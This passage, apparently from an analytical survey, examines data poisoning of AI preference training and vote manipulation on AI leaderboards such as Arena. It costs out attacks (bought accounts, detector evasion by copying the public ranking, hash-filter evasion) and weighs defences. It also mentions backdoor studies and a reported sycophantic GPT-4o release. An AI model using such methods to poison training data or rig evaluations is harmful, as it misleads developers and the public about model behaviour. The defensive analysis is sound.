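The model's scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a routine test of its abilities would not have revealed the attack. But apart from the insecure code, the attack mostly failed when the model answered freely. Even when 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were poisoned, only 16% of free answers contained the attacker's claim. Hillel and colleagues call the results under DPO comparable to those of their main training method, but the DPO figures they report are much lower, at 11% when the model chose between answers and 5% when it answered freely.

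### Share or absolute number

Hillel and colleagues found that success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. This seems to contradict the leaderboard studies, in which the number of false votes had to grow with the number of honest ones. It also seems to contradict *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025), a theoretical study of attackers who add new comparisons. According to Yang and colleagues' summary, that study shows that the number of added comparisons must grow in proportion to the size of the original dataset.

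The difference probably depends on how many honest comparisons are relevant to the attacker's aim. In the flattery example they all are, so an attacker facing twice as many honest comparisons needs about twice as many false ones. If the attacker's claim is about an animal that no honest judge has mentioned, adding honest comparisons on other subjects does little to counteract it. Hillel and colleagues suggest a similar explanation.

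Their ordinary examples came from a general-purpose dataset, but a popular chatbot would have many honest users asking about the stock market and rating the answers. The finding may therefore apply much more to obscure subjects than to common ones.

Earlier studies reported even smaller shares. *SAFER* (2025) cites one in which poisoning 0.5% of the data planted a backdoor, and another in which flipping 0.3% of labels was enough to manipulate a model. A backdoor is harmful behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a hidden signal. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) is an early study of this kind of attack. These figures are consistent with Wu's 16–33%, because planting one narrow behaviour with carefully chosen data is much easier than degrading a whole reward model with random errors.

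### Flipped labels as a stand-in for a lying annotator

Many of these studies change labels in a finished dataset, which is an offline attack. For example, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) assumes that the developer receives a fixed dataset in which an attacker has flipped up to K labels. Outsiders usually can't edit a company's private data, so the results are relevant to most annotators only if flipped labels closely resemble the false answers a dishonest annotator would give.

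If a company pays for a fixed number of comparisons, a lying annotator takes the place of an honest one. Where the honest annotator would have answered differently, the lie has the same effect as flipping a stored comparison, although the annotator never touches the stored data. Users' ratings are normally added to everyone else's, so a false rating from a user is an insertion.

An attacker who flips stored labels can search the whole dataset for the most useful ones, whereas an annotator can lie only about the pairs they receive, without knowing what comes next. Wu's random swaps are more realistic because they don't involve such a search, but they spread errors evenly over the data, while one annotator's lies would be concentrated in that annotator's share of the work. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) models the liar as someone who answers consistently according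 to false preferences. Such a person may be harder to detect than one who contradicts themselves.

### What happens to a false label in a live stream

Few studies consider an attacker who can watch the data stream and react to it. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) does, but its test of reward learning uses ratings of single answers and a simple linear model. Hillel and colleagues built their own user logs and did not attack a live product. A company's checks could make a real attack much harder than these experiments suggest.

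Quality checks need far more answers to detect an annotator who lies occasionally than one who always lies. In one of Wu's experiments, participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56% of the time. If honest annotators do no better, someone who always lies would agree 44% of the time, and about 180 checked answers would distinguish the two with a 5% risk of error either way. Someone who lies in one answer out of ten would agree only 1.2 points less often than an honest annotator, and detecting that would take about 18,000 checked answers.

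Selecting workers by reputation may not help much either. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) describes a project that hired people to label the opinions in Reddit posts. All of them had approval rates of at least 98% on earlier tasks, but several labelled posts without reading them. The researchers found these workers by flagging anyone who agreed with the majority of seven others less than 25% of the time. Someone who gave false labels only on selected posts would easily pass this test. Ordinary users are even harder to check, because companies have fewer ways to monitor them than to monitor hired annotators, as *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out.

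Having several annotators label each comparison makes lying less effective but costs more. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each comparison in a set. Reward models trained on one randomly chosen label per pair did about as well as those trained only on unanimous pairs (71.0% and 70.9% accuracy in one test). A company concerned only with honest disagreement among annotators therefore has little reason to pay for three labels per pair.

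The experiment did not include a liar, who would have changed the result. Suppose honest annotators choose answer A over B two times in three, and a liar always chooses B. If the liar alone labels 100 such pairs, all 100 labels are for B. If the company adds two honest annotators and keeps only the pairs on which all three agree, about 11 labels remain. All of them are still for B, because the liar disagrees whenever both honest annotators choose A.

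Filtering could also weaken an attack that relies on many similar prompts. Meta removes near-duplicate prompts and limits each AI character to 3% of the conversations it samples. Unlike random sampling, these rules depend on content, so they could remove more false examples than honest ones. Hillel and colleagues did not test their attack against such a filter.

Retraining determines how soon a false label takes effect and how long the effect lasts. Meta added new batches of comparisons about once a month in late 2024, each time training a reward model on all the data so far. The September model correctly predicted 57% of the choices in one part of October's data, while the model trained with October's batch predicted 72%. Later models remained about as accurate on September's data as the September model had been. New labels evidently have a large effect on how a reward model judges new conversations,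 and later batches don't erase it. The effect of false labels would presumably last just as long unless someone found and removed them.

Some companies retrain much faster. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes a coding model that learns from its interactions with users and can have a new version every five hours. An attacker could see the results of a first attempt the same day and adjust the next one, though the company could also withdraw a bad version quickly.

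**Tests before release** are the last chance to catch a problem before a model reaches the public. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and reinforced their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably contributed. Nobody had attacked the system, but the case shows that users' ratings can help change a major model in ways its developer doesn't want. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the formal evaluations and trials with users looked good. It began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the rollout.

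## Defences during collection and in the aggregator

An operator can try to keep false comparisons out of the comparison graph, or choose an aggregator that tolerates them. Ma and colleagues doubt the first approach can work, because they think checking where a comparison came from costs far more than making one up. They give no prices, but most of the relevant ones are now available for public leaderboards of AI models.

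### The price of moving a model from third to first

Huang and colleagues split the cost of an attack into three parts:

total cost = ⌈N/m⌉ · (price of an account) + N · (price of an action) + (cost of learning to identify the target).

N is the number of actions the attacker needs, m is the maximum number the site allows per account, and the brackets mean rounding up. An action can be a vote or a battle, depending on which the site limits.

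Identification is a one-off cost. To train their classifier, Huang and colleagues collected 50 answers per prompt from each model, each up to 512 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). They estimate that this costs about $2.20 per prompt, or $440 for 200 prompts, with ten closed models at $5.00 per million tokens and twenty open ones at $1.80. Without defences, the attacker needs only one account and pays almost nothing per vote, so the whole attack costs roughly $440.

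In their simulation, moving GPT-4o from third place to first took 1,668 votes and 110,000 battles. If a site allows 100 battles per account, the attacker needs 1,100 accounts. Huang and colleagues don't say what an account costs, but researchers at the University of Cambridge have measured something close to it. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) describes their index, which tracks what dealers charge to receive the text message that confirms a new account. It covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025:

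| Country | One verification | 1,100 verifications |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | $0.08 | $88 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $110 |
| United States | $0.26 | $286 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $3,564 |
| Japan | $4.93 | $5,423 |

Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the research, calls the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025). The Cambridge team attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules. These rules protect a website only if it takes into account where its users registered, because an attacker can otherwise buy accounts from the cheapest country.

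Some of the purchased phone numbers also fail. When the team tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large dealer's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. An attacker who paid for every failure at the worse dealer would spend about $1,360 instead of $286. These figures exclude the software and the separate internet connections that make 1,100 accounts look unrelated.

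Huang and colleagues suggest that a site could do more by rejecting or down-weighting votes on previously used prompts. The attacker then has to train a new classifier for each prompt. The attack requires far more resources if the site counts a prompt as used after any battle, even one without a vote, because otherwise the attacker can resubmit the same prompt until the target appears and only then vote.

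| Rules on the site | Accounts at the US price | Identification | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | almost nothing | $440 | $440 |
| 100 battles per account | $286 | $440 | $726 |
| The same, with a fresh prompt for each vote | $286 | $3,670 | about $4,000 |
| The same, with a fresh prompt for each battle | $286 | $242,000 | about $242,000 |

The third total leaves out the roughly 5,000 extra votes that the classifier's false alarms would cause. Those votes would raise the cost of prompts to about $15,000.

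The last total would deter most people, but only if the attacker has to buy 50 answers from each of 30 models for every prompt. Fleisig and colleagues identified closed models by generating one answer from the target model and measuring how similar it was to the unidentified answer. At $5.00 per million tokens, one answer costs about a quarter of a cent, so 110,000 prompts would cost around $280. The method often misidentifies closed models, so an outsider would waste many votes, but a company promoting its own model could use its own records instead.

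A strict rule on prompts would also discard honest votes. LMArena (now Arena) reported that around 70% of prompts each month were fresh, so the rule could affect up to 30% of prompts.

### Checking everyone to stop a few

These prices support Ma and colleagues' claim for open websites, because the site has to check everyone while the attacker needs relatively few accounts. Even a check that costs each honest visitor almost nothing, such as signing in with a Google account, adds up. The votes in Huang and colleagues' simulation came from 477,322 users, or 434 for each of the attacker's 1,100 accounts. If a check costs one cent per honest user, the total is about $4,800. The check then has to raise the price of each fake account by at least $4.30 before it costs the attacker more than it costs all the honest users together.

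Rate limits improve this ratio by forcing the attacker to buy more accounts. With a limit of ten battles per account, the attack needs 11,000 accounts, which cost about $2,900 at the US price. With a limit of four, it needs 27,500 accounts, which cost about $7,200. At the lower limit, the same one-cent check pays for itself if it raises the price of a fake account by 18 cents.

Low limits also affect honest users. Huang and colleagues suggest setting the limit at a point in the distribution of honest use, such as the median. The average user cast only 3.5 votes, so a limit of 100 would affect few people, but a limit at the median could restrict up to half of users, including the most active.

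In the formula, m is a lifetime limit, but most rate limits reset. If each account can take part in 100 battles a day, 37 accounts, which cost less than $10 in total, can complete 110,000 battles in a month. Such a limit mainly delays the attack. The delay matters to an attacker betting on the ranking at a fixed date, but not to a company that wants its model to look better by next quarter.

**CAPTCHAs**, puzzles meant to tell people from programs, make each action slower or more expensive. Huang and colleagues note that solving services usually charge per puzzle, but give no price. At an assumed one cent each, 110,000 puzzles would cost the attacker $1,100. If a puzzle takes ten seconds, the attacker would need about 300 hours to solve them all by hand, while the honest voters in the simulation would have spent at least 4,600 hours on theirs.

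Requiring a login can also change who votes. Huang and colleagues warn that people may behave differently when they aren't anonymous, so a ranking with fewer false votes could reflect a different group of honest voters.

### Testing voting patterns

A site that can link votes to an account can check whether they look honest. Huang and colleagues propose a test that starts from past votes, which show how likely an ordinary user is to make each choice. The site multiplies these probabilities over a user's votes to get a likelihood L, and calculates

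T = −2 ln L.

Unlikely choices make T large. The site then simulates many honest users with the same number of votes and flags the real user if fewer than 1% of the simulated users have a T at least as large.

Suppose honest users pick the weaker model in 30% of battles. A user with 20 votes fails the test if at least 12 went to the weaker model. At that point the test catches only about a quarter of users who vote at random. After 100 votes the threshold is 42, and the test catches about 96% of them. A user with only three votes can't fail, because an honest user would pick the weaker model all three times with a probability of 2.7%, which is above the test's cutoff.

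An attacker can use the published ranking to avoid detection. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the test could identify an attacker who always voted for the target and otherwise chose at random, but not one who followed the public ranking in the other battles. The test detects only improbable votes, so a user who always picks the favourite gets the lowest possible T. If the target is already near the top, even voting for it every time may look normal.

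The test also flags honest people. With 477,322 users, a 1% error rate would remove up to 4,800 of them, over four times the number of fake accounts in the example. The actual number would be smaller because most people vote too rarely to fail the test. But the test relies on honest users sharing the same preferences, so it is most likely to remove active users with unusual needs, such as those who write in a language that the leading models handle badly.

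Fleisig and colleagues suggest looking for users whose votes always help one model, because honest votes on unrelated models should sometimes help it and sometimes hurt it. They acknowledge that the attack would be hard to detect if the attacker spread the votes over a group of users or manipulated only some votes.

They also recommend stopping people from viewing many comparisons without voting. Huang and colleagues' attacker voted in only 1.5% of battles, which would be easy to notice. But forcing an attacker to vote could backfire, since Min and colleagues found that voting strategically in every battle was more efficient than voting only when the target appeared.

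### Publishing a slightly false ranking

To catch attackers who copy the public ranking, Huang and colleagues propose adding random noise to the scores before publishing them. The site keeps the true scores and compares two explanations of each user's votes:

Λ = (probability of the votes under the published scores) / (probability of the votes under the true scores).

A large Λ suggests that the user has been following the false scores. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, but the published scores imply that B wins 60% of the time. If an attacker copies the published odds, the site needs about 57 of the attacker's votes on pairs like this one before the average evidence of copying reaches 100 to 1.

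That much noise moves the gap between A and B by about 140 rating points. If the true figure is 52% and the published scores reverse it to 48%, the gap moves by only 28 points, but reaching the same level of evidence takes about 1,400 votes. Huang and colleagues found the same trade-off in simulations, where more noise made attackers easier to detect but the published ranking less accurate.

Their formula for the test also seems wrong. They calculate the probability of a vote for a model by multiplying its chances of beating each of the others. That product is the chance of winning every contest, not of receiving a particular vote, and these probabilities don't add up to one. A version that uses the two models in each battle would avoid the problem.

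The noise is useful only while attackers can't find the true scores. If the site gives every user different noise, an attacker with 1,100 accounts can average the published scores and reduce the noise by a factor of about 33. If everyone sees the same noise, the attacker can check the ranking against released votes or another leaderboard. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* says the site releases part of its data and the code for its rankings so that anyone can audit the rankings. Allowing such audits while hiding the true scores would be hard.

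### The defences Arena uses

When Huang and colleagues wrote their paper, Arena already had rate limits, malicious-user detection and Cloudflare's bot detection, and was adding logins and Google's reCAPTCHA. Its current pages contain both strict and permissive rules.

| Defence | Arena's practice |
|---|---|
| Accounts | Visitors can explore the site without one. An account needs a Google login or a confirmed email address, and temporary addresses don't work. |
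| Rate limits | Limits apply to each model and to all chats together. Logged-in users get higher limits. |
| Repeated prompts | For the most frequent 0.5% of prompts, Arena keeps only a limited number of votes. This removes about 10% of all votes. |
| Prompts that ask for a model's name | An AI classifier finds them, and Arena discards the votes. They make up less than 4% of the total. |
| Unusual voting | Since September 2025, Arena has removed votes from users with statistically anomalous patterns. |

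A help page by Arena (2026) lists several features that require a login. The list doesn't include the anonymous text battles that feed the main ranking, so an attacker may not need to buy accounts. According to a second help page by Arena (2026), honest users who reach a rate limit can only wait, since no paid plan removes it. Arena still invites people in its FAQ to submit as many prompts and votes as they like.

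Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes the filters. The rule on repeated prompts would probably catch an attacker who used the same 200 prompts for 110,000 battles, an average of 550 times each. But it detects only exact copies, by comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from the text. Changing a word gives a prompt a new hash and might not change the answers enough to confuse the classifier.

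The changelog doesn't explain how Arena decides that a voting pattern is anomalous. It describes the aim as removing votes that are arbitrary rather than based on quality. That description fits random voters better than attackers who imitate honest ones. LMSYS (2024) said it had published its method for identifying anomalous users. This helps outsiders check that the site treats voters fairly, but it also lets an attacker test a voting plan in advance.

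A change to Arena's video leaderboards was probably more effective. Since March 2026, only the person who wrote a prompt can vote on the resulting videos. Before that, people voted through Discord and could judge videos made from other people's prompts, so an attacker could look for useful pairs, much like the attacker in Ma and colleagues' experiments. In May, Arena also began counting votes from a random tenth of its direct chats, which it turns into anonymous battles. Direct chat requires a login, and an attacker can't predict which session will become a battle.

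An anonymous Reddit user claimed to have beaten Arena's defences and cast false votes to win bets on its ranking. Arena's operators disputed that such an attack would work. The post has since disappeared, and nobody seems to have confirmed either account.

Arena can also remove votes after it has counted them. In July 2026, it recalculated the scores of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards. It gave no reason, and nothing suggests manipulation. A site can undo an attack months later in the same way if it has kept each vote with its date and account, instead of only the table of counts.

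### Giving less weight to wins by weak models

False votes can also help a target by making weak models beat its rivals. Fleisig and colleagues propose an aggregator that gives such wins less weight. They adapt a variant of the Borda count in which a voter's first choice gets 1 point, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on.

In the earlier election with five voters, A's two supporters could make A win under the ordinary Borda count by moving B to last place. Under the harmonic version, B starts with 4 points and A with 3.5. Moving B to last place lowers its score only to 3.67, so B still wins. The Pacific island state of Nauru uses the harmonic version. Fleisig and colleagues cite research that found people there try the same strategies as in Kiribati, apparently with much less success.

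Voters on a leaderboard don't rank every model, so Fleisig and colleagues first rank the models by their head-to-head results. They multiply each win by a weight that depends on the winner's rank r:

weight = (1 − β) + β/r.

They then fit the Bradley-Terry model as usual. With β = 0, every win counts equally. With β = 0.75, a win by the top model has a weight of 1, a win by the second 0.625 and a win by the tenth 0.325.

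They tested this defence against someone who adds as many as ten copies of a helpful model, but not against false votes. The last column below converts their tau values into the number of pairs, out of 1,485, that the new weights reorder when there is no attack.

| β | Largest gain from added models | Average best gain | Pairs reordered without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 places | 2.74 | 0 |
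| 0.25 | 14 | 2.74 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 2.63 | 19 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2.81 | 40 |
| 1.00 | 12 | 4.39 | 110 |

Fleisig and colleagues prefer β = 0.75, which cuts the largest gain from 15 places to 8 but slightly raises the average gain. Setting β to 0.5 reduces both and changes the honest ranking less, so it may be better for site operators who want to limit ordinary gains as well as extreme ones.

The thirty-comparison example suggests that the defence protects against indirect attacks but could make some false votes more powerful by increasing the effect of a narrow head-to-head lead. Six false wins for C over A put B first under an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, but with β = 0.75, A stays first, with a score of 0.50 against B's 0.31. Three false wins for B over A produce a tie under the ordinary fit, but with β = 0.75 they put B well ahead, at 0.57 to 0.34. They give B a 7–6 record against A, so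 B becomes the top item in the preliminary ranking and all its wins gain weight.

To counter attacks that use many similar prompts, Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping the prompts and giving each group equal weight. This would limit the effect of submitting many questions in Hungarian, but could make small groups tempting targets. If the Hungarian group had 500 votes and the English group had 50,000, each Hungarian vote would count 100 times as much as an English one.

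They also outline a version of Bradley-Terry that avoids fixed groups. It replaces each answer's score with a sum over similar prompts and answers, so that repeating similar comparisons has less and less effect. They haven't tested it and warn that measuring all the similarities could take a lot of computation.

### Recovering the true scores from corrupted data

Other researchers have looked for aggregators with proven guarantees. In *Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Comparisons in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions* (2020), Agarwal and colleagues study an attacker who knows the honest comparisons and the true scores, and can insert, delete or change comparisons. They work out how much corruption the data can contain while still determining a unique set of true scores. They also give a pruning algorithm that provably removes the corruption under certain conditions.

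A simple case shows why there must be a limit. Suppose five items are equally good, and honest judges have compared every pair so often that the results are almost exact. The attacker changes one item's results against two of the other four, so that it seems three times as strong as those two. Two pairs now support one score for the item and two support another, and no algorithm can tell which are genuine. If the attacker changes only one pair, the other three still support the true score and form a majority.

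Pruning is possible because Bradley-Terry scores have to be consistent across pairs. If A is twice as strong as B, and B is three times as strong as C, then A should be six times as strong as C and beat it six times in seven. A pair whose results contradict what many other pairs imply is suspicious, but it might also reflect a real circular preference, in which case removing it discards genuine data.

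This kind of check works best when the attacker concentrates on a few pairs. Arena spreads the target's battles over many opponents. GPT-4o had 77,509 votes, so 1,668 false ones would add only about 2%, and no single pair would stand out. Ma and colleagues also describe an attacker who generates comparisons from a Bradley-Terry model with the target scores, so the false data are consistent with one another too. They object that earlier guarantees hold only against attackers who are limited in where and how much they can change the counts.

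*Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine, 2022) limits the number of dishonest voters instead. In computing, "Byzantine" participants may do anything, including work together. In this model, they also know the true scores, the honest votes and the algorithm. The paper shows that even a small constant share of such voters can spoil Rank Centrality. Its own algorithm produces a reliable ranking as long as honest voters are in the majority, and it proves that no algorithm can do so for all possible scores once Byzantine voters outnumber honest ones.

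The limit of one half applies only when the aggregator has enough votes from each person to compare one voter's record with another's. Without those records, a false share of just over one sixth can reverse a 60–40 lead, as calculated earlier. With only two items and one vote per person, 20 false votes for B turn 60–40 into 60–60. Honest judges would produce the same result if the items were equally good, so no algorithm can tell the two cases apart.

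Arena users cast an average of 3.5 votes each, which leaves very little to compare. If the site counted only people who voted often, it would have longer records to compare, but an attacker would have fewer honest voters to outnumber. Buying enough accounts to outnumber all 477,322 users would cost about $124,000 at the US price. If only one user in a hundred qualified, it would cost about $1,200, though the attacker would also have to give each fake account a long enough record.

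### Where a limit on false votes can come from

Most of these guarantees assume a limit on the attacker, and the operator of the dueling-bandit defence must know the maximum number of flips in advance. Even with Khosravi and Huo's certificates, the operator needs to know whether the actual number of false records is below the certified limit.

The calculation for two items is short. Suppose a share q of all the votes on A and B may be false. In the worst case, all the false votes favour the apparent leader, so A has an honest lead only if its share of all the votes exceeds

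½ + q/2.

| Largest possible false share | Share of votes A needs | Rating lead A needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | more than 50.5% | 3 points |
| 5% | more than 52.5% | 17 points |
| 10% | more than 55% | 35 points |
| 30% | more than 65% | 108 points |

A site that can keep the share of false votes below 1% can therefore defend all but its closest results. If it can only keep the share below 10%, it can't be sure of the order of two models 30 points apart, however many votes it has.

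The operator has to work out q from how the site collects votes, not from the votes themselves, because a clever attacker can make false votes look honest. With five million honest votes and a limit of 100 per account, an attacker needs about 500 accounts to cast 1% of the total, which would cost around $130 at the US price. If the limit resets every day, 17 accounts can cast the same number of votes in a month. An open site with cheap accounts therefore has little basis for assuming that the false share is below 1%.

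Random pairing prevents an attacker from concentrating all their votes on one pair, but they can still concentrate them in a particular period. Arena lists a new model after at least 1,000 votes, and about 50 false votes among the first 1,000 would make up 5% of them. Later votes would reduce that share, but perhaps not before people had read about the model's rank.

With a closed panel, an operator can justify a much firmer limit on the share of poisoned data. If the operator hires 94 people, checks their identities and gives each the same number of comparisons, five liars can supply at most 5.3% of the data. The operator can then choose an aggregator that tolerates that share, provided no more than five of the 94 lie.
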